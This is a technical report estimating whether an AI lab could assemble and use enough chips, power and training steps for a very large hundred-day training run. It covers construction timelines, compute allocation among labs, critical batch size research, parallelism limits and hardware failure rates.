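Other projects take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch AI follows. Epoch AI estimates that a site will start running 150 days after workers finish the roof, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. The example lab has only about 80 days before it must start training, so even a building that got its roof on the day of the decision would normally open more than two months too late.

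The record for computing power at one site has nevertheless doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth, 2.7-fold a year, for the leading company-owned systems. The first sites large enough for the whole example run are due at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and at Hyperion in January 2028, with 3.7 million. Until then, a lab would have to split the run across several sites.

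Projected dates can slip, and projects can change hands or shrink. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the company's planned US sites, notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, that Lordstown, Ohio, banned further data centres, and that residents opposed a site in Michigan. Epoch AI also expected equipment to be hard to obtain at this scale.

### Power connections, packaging and memory

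At many sites, connecting to the electricity grid is the slowest step. The utility has to study the effect of the new load, plan upgrades, order equipment, build lines and substations, and get regulators' approval. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* says this process took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, because the sites are larger and grid operators have more requests than they can handle. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large transformers alone.

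A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, often with gas turbines, but generators have long delivery times too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to expand. The largest US power stations, those above 3 GW, had most recently taken about five years to build, and the example run would need nearly all of one station's output.

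Data centres can open in one or two years only because developers usually start with a site that already has much of what they need, such as power connections and permits. Demand for these sites makes them scarce. Anthropic's five data centres belong to several developers in different power markets, so Anthropic could use connections, permits and equipment the developers already had, and the developers could build in parallel. A lab that wants to build quickly has to find enough owners willing to sell or lease what they have, and prices rise when several labs are looking at once.

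Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held back production of AI chips in 2025, while processors did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. HBM sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging is the process that joins the two. Epoch AI had named the same two constraints in its 2024 forecast. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in US data centres, so a lab that switches from Nvidia to another designer may still have to wait for the same factories.

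The memory shortage spread to other products in 2026. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than the year before, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. AI companies have so far outbid phone makers, which helps explain how AI chip output could keep growing during a shortage. But much of the memory is now committed in advance, so a lab that placed a new order in December 2026 would be behind everyone who already had an agreement.

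The example run would need a plausible share of world production. The global stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the industry sold around 13 million that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they averaged about 8 million a quarter, and the run would need a little over a third of one quarter's supply. But most of those chips are already sold, so the lab would have to persuade other buyers to give up their places in line.

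### How labs divide the chips they have

A lab can instead use chips that are already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of the five labs that had the most at the end of 2025. The estimates include rented chips but exclude chips that parent companies such as Google use for other purposes.

| Lab | Chips in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the example run's needs |
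|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 60% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 54% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 41% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 34% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 21% |

At that point no lab could have completed the example training run in a hundred days, even if it had stopped all its other work. Labs' stocks of chips have grown quickly since. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and thinks their computing power would roughly quadruple over the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 4.8 million.

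These figures may be too high. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, You reports, a rate of about $40 billion a year. At $1.50 per hour for an H100-equivalent, that would pay for about 3 million of them. Anthropic may well pay less, since it rents large numbers of Google's and Amazon's own chips, but with 3 million it would need nearly all of its chips for the example run, rather than the roughly 60% it would need with 4.8 million.

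How much compute a lab can shift to a training run also depends on how it already uses its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Final training runs were a small part of the research half. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only 9.6% of that spending to the final runs of released models. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

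Denain and Wu found something similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They took the estimated FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted them to dollars using assumed utilization and rental prices, and compared the result with research spending from about three months earlier. Training the released models accounted for an estimated 22.6% of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training compute went to a single video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs probably took a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

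The 9.6% figure is an average over a year, but a final run occupies its chips for only part of a year, so stopping other research would have made OpenAI's final runs less than ten times larger. If all of that compute had gone into a single hundred-day run, the run would have used about 35% of OpenAI's research chips while it lasted. Giving it the rest of those chips would have made it about three times larger. Adding the chips that served customers would have less than doubled it again, since OpenAI put more than half its compute into research that year.

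GPT-6 Astra's training run suggests that labs now have more room to scale up with the chips they already have. The run used roughly 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That is a seventh of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and presumably a smaller share of what it had by the time it trained the model.

Anthropic published a snapshot of its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and the 6% figure doesn't show how much of the rest went to training runs. At that share, a lab could free very few chips for a large run by cutting safety research.

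### What a lab gives up

In 2026, labs did not have enough chips to serve their customers, and serving customers brings in the money that pays for all their other chips. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) described heavy users who reached their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working days around peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year and were still not buying enough compute to meet demand. By June, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply capacity, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

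The example run would cost Anthropic roughly $4 billion in revenue over a hundred days if revenue fell in proportion to the chips taken from customers. Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That puts revenue for the quarter at about $17 billion. If Anthropic has 4.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and divides them evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, the run would take every research chip and about 23% of those serving customers. Anthropic might lose more if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

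Experiments are harder to price. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, progress in AI software depends on both researchers' work and the compute to test their ideas. The article uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If OpenAI had 7 million H100-equivalents and used half of them for research, the example run would take about 84% of the research chips and none of the chips that serve customers. The formula then gives 0.16^0.45, or about 44% of the usual rate of progress, so over a hundred days OpenAI would lose about 56 days' worth of improvements. Nobody has tested the formula on such a drastic cut, and researchers would also learn something from the large run. Still, the formula suggests that stopping most experiments for three months would be a serious but probably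 not crippling loss.

Renting another company's chips avoids both losses if the lab can find enough. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That gave it a finished data centre without the usual wait. The example run would need nearly ten times as many chips as Colossus 1 has. Hourly GPU prices had also risen by about 30% during the year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

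Denain and Wu assume that a chip with the H100's peak speed costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that price, running 2.9 million H100-equivalents for a hundred days would cost $10 to $21 billion. Newer chips should do the same work for less, though a lab that needed this many at short notice would pay more than the usual price. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would cover the run two to five times over.

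### Why a lab can move its chips only once

The size of a training run depends on how many chips the lab has, what share of them the run uses, and how long it lasts. The number of chips can keep growing, but the share can't exceed 100%, or about 80% if the lab wants to keep serving any users.

Suppose the example lab used a seventh of its chips for its 10^27 run, as OpenAI did for Astra if its chips are counted at the end of 2025, and that its stock of chips triples each year. In six months the stock would grow 1.7-fold, so a run ten times larger and equally long would need about 83% of it. The lab could just about manage that. But the next tenfold increase would have to come entirely from new chips, which would take a little over two years at the same rate of growth. By then the lab would also want to return chips to experiments and customers, which would make the next run smaller.

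Epoch AI describes a similar limit for the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the total by renting chips that others would have used. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

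Fast growth in the largest runs can therefore be a poor guide to future growth. A lab that moves chips from other work to training can increase its training compute tenfold in a year when its data centres grow only threefold. Extrapolating from that year would greatly overestimate the next year's growth.

### The example run by each route

New construction alone cannot provide enough chips and power for the example run in six months. A company starting in December 2026 would need 2.9 million H100-equivalents and at least 3 GW of power by late February. The fastest comparable site took about 17 months to reach just over a third of that. In late 2025, the 13 large US data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* together held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

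Only the largest labs could free up enough chips for the run by moving them from other work. If OpenAI has about 7 million H100-equivalents, it would need roughly 40% of them. It could keep serving its customers at the usual level but would lose most of its experiments for a hundred days. Anthropic would have to stop its research and cut into its service as well. A lab of SpaceXAI's size would fall short even if it stopped all its other work, and SpaceXAI has already rented out some of its best capacity.

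These totals include chips that may be hard to use together. The five largest sites that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI had about 2.55 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, counting projected openings, and OpenAI shares three of them with Microsoft. Unless the estimate of 7 million for OpenAI is wrong, the rest must be at smaller or untracked sites. OpenAI would probably have to train across at least four campuses. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips in Indiana, Nvidia's in Memphis and Google's in New York State, and software written for one kind of chip needs considerable work to run on another.

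In December 2026, one or two labs could plausibly get enough chips for the run in time, at a high but bearable cost, because they ordered them one to three years earlier. In late 2027, the same run might fit on a single new campus and use a much smaller share of a leading lab's chips.

OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by disclosing its data centre capacity for the end of 2026. Its reported capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. If the 2026 figure is 5 or 6 GW, OpenAI has enough chips for the example run with plenty left over. If it is closer to 3 GW, the company would have to stop nearly everything else to do the run. The total would be more useful if OpenAI also gave a breakdown by site and chip type, and the amount already promised to customers.

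Outsiders would also need to know how much of a lab's compute its largest run uses while it is under way. To verify an agreed slowdown, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute and that an outside auditor check the figures. Their main categories include serving customers, idle chips and research that makes models more capable. That research category combines training and experiments, so the published totals would not show how many chips a lab could still move into a run. The proposed internal logs would show this, because they record the owner, chip type and time of each job. A lab could use these logs to publish the share of its chips in its largest run as well.

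## Whether more chips can make a run finish sooner

Doubling a lab's chips halves the length of its training run only if utilization stays the same. Utilization usually falls, because part of the work has to happen in order, with each update to the parameters starting from the result of the previous one. A run needs at least a certain number of these updates, or steps, and each step takes at least a certain time, so the run has a minimum duration no matter how many chips the lab has.

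A lab can cut the number of steps by processing more tokens in each one. A larger batch can also be split across more chips. Whether extra chips shorten the run therefore depends largely on how big the batch can get before additional tokens stop improving the update.

### The trade-off between steps and data

Each batch gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. When a batch has few tokens, the estimate is mostly noise, and two batches can give quite different directions. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the computation but barely improves the step.

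McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let G be the true gradient, H the curvature of the loss around the current parameters, and Σ the variation in the gradient from one example to another. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the estimate by B. A step of size ε then changes the expected loss by approximately

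−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the benefit of moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. The best step size balances the two and lowers the loss by

ΔL = ΔLmax / (1 + Bnoise/B), where Bnoise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

Here ΔLmax is the improvement from a step without noise, and Bnoise, the noise scale, is the batch size at which noise halves that improvement.

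Suppose a run without noise would need Smin steps, and the noise scale stays constant. With batches of size B, each step achieves less, so the run needs S = Smin(1 + Bnoise/B) steps. It processes E = B × S examples, which equals Smin(B + Bnoise). As B shrinks towards zero, E approaches its minimum, Emin = Smin × Bnoise. Dividing each total by its minimum gives S/Smin − 1 = Bnoise/B and E/Emin − 1 = B/Bnoise. Multiplying these together gives

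(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. To calculate it, researchers train at many batch sizes and fit this curve to the results. For a language model, E is the number of tokens, so it also measures compute.

| Batch size relative to critical | Steps relative to minimum | Data and compute relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
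| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose a lab doubles both its batch size and its number of chips, so that each step takes the same time as before. If the original batch was a tenth of the critical size, the run finishes in 55% of the time and uses 9% more compute. If the original batch was already at the critical size, the run takes 75% of the time and uses 50% more compute.

The derivation makes the unrealistic assumptions of a simple loss surface and a perfectly chosen step size. The curve still fitted most of the experiments well, which ranged from recognizing digits to playing the video game Dota. The critical batch size rose during training. For a small language model, it started at about 700 tokens and averaged 100,000 over the run.

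The curve is wrong for very small batches. It implies that a batch of one makes the best use of data, but real models get worse when the batch is below a certain size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a three-term formula that allows for both. A lab trying to finish quickly will usually want a batch above the optimal size but not far above the critical one.

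### How the critical batch size grows

A larger run generally uses both a larger model and more data, so researchers had to vary the two separately to see which one raises the critical batch size. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would under perfect scaling. This definition gives a size roughly a fifth of the one McCandlish's gives.

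With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, their fit implies that a model eight times larger can use a batch only about 20% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, eight times more data allows a batch about 2.7 times larger. The critical size grows roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.47. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the law in tokens:

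critical batch size ≈ 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Power Lines*, using a different training setup and hundreds of models, some trained on as many as 1,280 tokens per parameter. Their results also give an idea of how much an oversized batch raises the loss. A model with 610 million parameters, trained on about 12 billion tokens, reached its best loss of 2.563 with 252 text sequences per batch. The loss was 2.592 with 1,008 sequences and 2.891 with 8,064, even after the researchers retuned the training settings.

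A lab short of time may therefore do better with a smaller model and more data. Each step is then faster, and the extra data allows a larger batch. The number of steps still rises, because the batch grows more slowly than the data. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run with ten times the compute uses 3.2 times the data and, under Zhang's law, needs about 1.8 times as many steps.

That law gives about 89 million tokens for the example run, which trains on 180 trillion tokens. But the run would use more than 7,000 times as much data as Zhang's largest experiments, so a small error in the exponent would change the estimate substantially. An exponent of 0.42 would give about 57 million tokens, and one third would give 26 million.

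In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found signs of a lower ceiling. They took saved copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, from different points in training and continued training each copy with several batch sizes. After 2 billion more tokens, they identified the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. In both models, this size rose quickly from near zero as training progressed, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens.

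This plateau may be partly an effect of the method. Changing the batch size disturbs training for a while, and at 16.8 million tokens per batch, a test of 2 billion tokens leaves only about 120 steps to recover. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give larger values. They also found that the noise scale, which many researchers had used because it takes less compute than measuring the critical batch size, underestimated that size by several orders of magnitude.

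A lab can use the rise by starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run. In a test on 608 billion tokens, this took 43% fewer steps than using small batches throughout and gave a slightly better loss, 2.543 against 2.549. Using large batches from the beginning took 75% fewer steps and ended at 2.551. A lab with a deadline might well accept a loss 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's, although the large-batch model also did slightly worse on text from question-answering tests.

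### Better optimizers and sparse models

The critical size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the parameters. Most labs have used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each matrix of parameters as a whole, so they can account for how its parameters vary together.

In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), AdamW needed more data than Muon to reach the same loss, and the gap did not shrink as batches grew. Khona, Vavre and colleagues extended the comparison at Nvidia in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), training sparse models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP kept their quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Zhang's law, which came from experiments with a close relative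 of AdamW, would give a batch size of only about 13 million tokens for a dataset of 3 trillion.

Sparse models have a further advantage because each expert processes only part of the batch. If each token passes through 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives on average one thirty-second of the batch, or about 1.9 million tokens from a batch of 60 million. Other parts of the model process every token, so Khona and colleagues expect those parts to set the limit.

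Smaller experiments gave similar results. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in training runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The loss varied by no more than 0.004 across these batch sizes, although Zhang's law predicts a critical batch size of about 900,000 tokens for that much data.

Developers have already used batches of this size in large runs. Meta raised the batch size for Llama 3.1 405B in stages to 16 million tokens, and DeepSeek used about 63 million for most of the pretraining of its sparse model V3. For the example run, 16 million looks cautious, and 60 million looks achievable with a good optimizer.

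### Four ways to divide the work

Within each step, a lab has four main ways to spread the calculation over its chips.

In **data parallelism**, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. They combine their gradients once per step, before the update.

In **pipeline parallelism**, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass their results along. The software cuts the batch into smaller pieces so that later chips can start before the earlier ones have finished the whole batch. With eight stages and a simple schedule, the chips are idle 88% of the time if the batch stays whole and 18% if the software cuts it into 32 pieces. Better schedules can remove nearly all of this waiting.

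In **tensor parallelism**, chips split individual matrix multiplications among themselves. They have to combine results after every one or two multiplications, so this method needs the fastest connections.

In **expert parallelism**, which works only for sparse models, different chips hold different experts, and the software sends each token to the chips that hold its assigned experts.

Large runs combine these methods, because the number of chips is the number of divisions in each method multiplied together. The Falcon-180B run, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs. The example run could not use data parallelism alone, because its 9 trillion parameters take up 18 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, about a hundred times the memory of one Grace Blackwell GPU.

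### When moving data takes longer than arithmetic

As a lab divides the same work among more chips, each chip gets smaller matrices to multiply. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic by only a factor of four. Below around 900 rows, an H100 using 8-bit arithmetic spends more time reading and writing numbers than multiplying them. Traffic between chips causes a similar problem.

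In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) built a simulator to find out when this becomes serious. For a run of a given size, it uses scaling rules to calculate the model's shape, the amount of data and the batch size. It then tries every way of combining the four forms of parallelism to find the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months.

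For dense models on H100s, utilization is estimated to drop below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, only twice the size of the example run. Beyond that size, more chips still make a run finish sooner, but they help less. Utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips makes the run about 60 to 70% faster.

Much further out, at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call a "latency wall". Latency is the delay before a calculation or message can finish, however small it is. Their estimate for one matrix multiplication, including communication with other chips, is about 9 microseconds. Each layer in their simplified model needs two multiplications on the way forward and another two delays of the same kind on the way back. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run takes 20N/B steps, where N is the number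 of parameters and B the batch size in tokens. It can finish in time only if

4 × layers × latency ≤ duration × B / 20N

A model with 120 layers, trained for three months on batches of 4 million tokens, can have at most about 400 trillion parameters, and training it at that size takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. At that point, more chips do not make the run faster.

### What moves the limits

Both limits depend strongly on the batch size, the number of layers and the deadline. For a given kind of chip, the number that can work efficiently on one run grows in proportion to B × N / layers. Multiplying by the duration gives the compute they can deliver. The compute the run needs grows with N². Setting the two equal gives

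largest efficient run ∝ (B × duration / layers)²

Halving the length of a run therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. On H100s, the limit falls from 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run to 5 × 10^27 FLOP for a six-week run. By the same rule, a run of 10^28 FLOP would stay efficient only if it lasted at least about 64 days.

The batch size is the most uncertain input. In their main scenario, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of compute, which gives about 24 million tokens for a dense run of 10^28 FLOP. When Epoch AI used Zhang's law in the simulator instead, the point at which efficiency falls moved from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A rule from DeepSeek's early work, in which batch size grows even faster, moved it to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The experiments since 2024 support larger batches than the main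 scenario assumes, so its limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is probably too low.

Depth matters just as much, but there is less evidence about it. The simulator makes larger models deeper because DeepMind did so in its Chinchilla experiments, which did not test whether that was the best choice. If wide, shallow models work about as well, labs have considerably more room to scale up training. Sparsity helps only if it permits larger batches. In the formula for the efficiency limit, a model with 16 times as many experts needs a batch four times as large to keep the limit the same.

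Faster chips do not automatically raise the limit. The H100 had a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic had improved more than its memory and network. Better connections between GPUs can raise it substantially. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that H100s in a SuperPOD, a system that extends Nvidia's fast NVLink connections beyond the usual eight GPUs, could stay efficient up to about 10^30 FLOP.

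Grace Blackwell systems connect 72 GPUs through NVLink. We can treat each group of 72 as one large chip and assume that each GPU can send 50 gigabytes a second outside the group. With the batch kept at 4 million tokens and the depth at 100 layers, the same formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a three-month run, ten times the limit for ordinary H100 systems. Latency has improved more slowly than any other aspect of the hardware since 2017, so the latency limit of 2 × 10^31 FLOP has probably risen much less.

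The simulator is also optimistic because its GPUs never fail, its experts always receive equal amounts of work, and most communication happens while the chips are computing. Real runs will fall short of these limits, but nobody has measured by how much at a million chips.

### The example run's steps

The example run's 180 trillion tokens divide into 3 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Over a hundred days, that leaves about 2.9 seconds per step. Smaller batches leave less time per step and give each of the 1.16 million GPUs less to do in it.

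| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Time per step | Tokens per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3 million | 2.9 seconds | 52 |
| 24 million | 7.5 million | 1.15 seconds | 21 |
| 16 million | 11.25 million | 0.77 seconds | 14 |

The last column is an average. In practice, a GPU would process many more tokens through a small part of the model.

Even the shortest of these steps takes far longer than the latency limit. Under the depth rule, a model of this size has about 280 layers, so each step takes at least 10 milliseconds. With unlimited chips, the run would take about 8 hours with the largest batch and 31 hours with the smallest.

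Efficiency sets a tighter limit, but it probably doesn't affect this run. With 280 layers, a batch of 16 million tokens gives a slightly higher ratio of batch size to depth than the one behind the estimate of 2 × 10^28, and a batch of 60 million gives five times that estimate's ratio, where higher is better. If the lab somehow got 2.3 million Grace Blackwell GPUs instead of 1.16 million, it could probably finish pretraining in a little over 50 days.

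The lab could still waste a lot of compute by misjudging the batch size. If the true critical size were 16 million tokens by McCandlish's definition, raising the batch from that size to 60 million would cut the number of steps by 37%. But reaching the same loss would require 2.4 times as much data and compute, so the run would take longer on a fixed number of chips.

### Training across several sites

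If OpenAI spread the example run over four campuses, the obvious approach would be to put complete copies of the model at each campus and use data parallelism between campuses, so that they communicate only once per step.

In the standard method of combining gradients, each of four sites would receive about 27 terabytes per step. This requires an average of 76 terabits per second into each site with batches of 60 million tokens, and about 280 terabits per second with batches of 16 million. One pair of optical fibres carries a few tens of terabits per second, and long-distance cables often contain hundreds of fibres, so the lab would need a substantial but not unprecedented private network. The lab would need more capacity than these averages if the software could send gradients during only part of each step.

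Distance barely slows data parallelism, because light takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, and a step takes 2.9 seconds. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over the same distance. With four such delays in each of 280 layers, the chips would spend 5.6 seconds of every step waiting for signals.

Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres, using data parallelism between large groups of chips. That shows the approach works, though on a much smaller run. The sites have to finish each step together, so the lab must give slower sites a smaller part of the batch. Balancing the work is harder if one site has a different kind of chip.

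A lab with weaker connections between its sites can let each site take many training steps independently and then combine the results. Google DeepMind researchers introduced one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It greatly reduces communication, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the lab would need to show that this does not harm a very large model. Epoch AI excludes such methods from its latency wall, which assumes that every update uses the gradients from the whole batch.

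### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

RL has a separate minimum time. Usually, the training program can't learn from an attempt until the model has finished it and the checking program has scored it. More chips let the lab run more attempts at once, but that doesn't shorten each attempt.

A model writes its tokens one after another, and each token has to pass through every layer. A dense model as large as the one in the example, with 280 layers and two delays of 9 microseconds in each, could write at most about 200 tokens per second, so an attempt of a million tokens would take at least 1.4 hours. Smaller or shallower models are faster, as are methods that guess several tokens ahead and check them together. Tools add more time, and the model may wait hours for a result if the task involves compiling a large program or running an experiment.

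If each round of attempts takes 10 hours, a lab can fit 240 rounds into a hundred days, compared with 3 million steps of pretraining. If each attempt includes a week-long experiment, it can fit 14. The lab also has to do most of its pretraining first, so RL will get only part of the hundred days.

Large batches partly make up for the small number of rounds that fit in an RL run on long tasks. McCandlish and colleagues expected tasks with rare rewards or long delays to have noisier gradients and therefore larger critical batch sizes. They measured average critical sizes of 400 to 8,000 frames for simple Atari games and 3 million for a one-against-one version of Dota, and estimated more than 8 million for the full five-against-five game. A lab doing RL on long tasks can therefore use a large number of chips effectively in each round.

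The lab can also start new attempts before the old ones finish and update the model whenever results arrive. OpenAI's Dota training worked roughly like this. But an attempt may then come from a version of the model that is many updates old, and what worked for that version may not work well for the current one. Alternatively, the lab can score parts of an attempt before it finishes, or train mostly on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. These methods probably reduce the minimum time much more for some tasks than for others.

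### Tests that would settle the matter

The example lab could measure its critical batch size before committing its chips. It could take a late saved copy of its 10^27 model and continue training it with batches of 16, 30, 60 and 120 million tokens, as Merrill and colleagues did with OLMo. If each test used 100 billion tokens, fifty times as many as theirs, the four tests together would use less than 1% of the original run's compute. The lab would then have to extrapolate to only about three times as much data, rather than the several thousand times as much needed to get from Zhang's experiments to the example run.

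A lab could test how well its hardware scales by running the planned software for a few hours on half of its chips and then on all of them, with the same model and batch size. If each step takes little more than half as long on the full set, doubling the chips again will probably still help. Running the test across all the planned sites would also show whether the network is fast enough.

Outsiders need the same figures from real runs: batch size, number of steps, number of chips at each site and utilization. For RL, they also need the typical length of an attempt and the number of updates. Meta published most of the pretraining figures for Llama 3.1 405B, but that run used only 16,000 GPUs. A comparable report on a run with several hundred thousand GPUs would do more to test the simulator than refining its assumptions further.

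## Whether a very large run can be kept working

The estimate that a million chips could finish the example run in a hundred days assumes they all keep working. Labs normally train synchronously, which means every chip has to finish its part of a step before any chip can start the next. One failed chip can therefore stop all the others until the software replaces it.

Some failures are obvious, such as a dead GPU or a broken cable. A chip that slows down is harder to find, because the others wait for it at every step and the whole run slows down. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which background programs and network problems slowed training by 35% on average. A chip can also return wrong results without reporting an error. Training can become numerically unstable even if every chip works correctly.

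### Meta's record for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, is dated but still the best-documented case. Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 H100s had 466 interruptions. Meta had planned 47, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Even so, the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled most interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

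*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

| Cause of unexpected interruptions | Llama 3.1 405B | Later Meta job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe devices | Negligible | 122 (18%) |
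| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent errors and other numerical faults | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Other | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |

Faulty GPUs had been the most common cause of problems, but Meta fixed specific faults and got faster at removing malfunctioning GPUs. Meanwhile, PCIe devices, which plug into a server's internal connections, went from causing almost no problems to being the second most common cause, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives.

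### From 16,000 chips to a million

Llama 3's training had one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, the example run, with 1.16 million GPUs, would be interrupted about 550 times a day, or once every 2.6 minutes.

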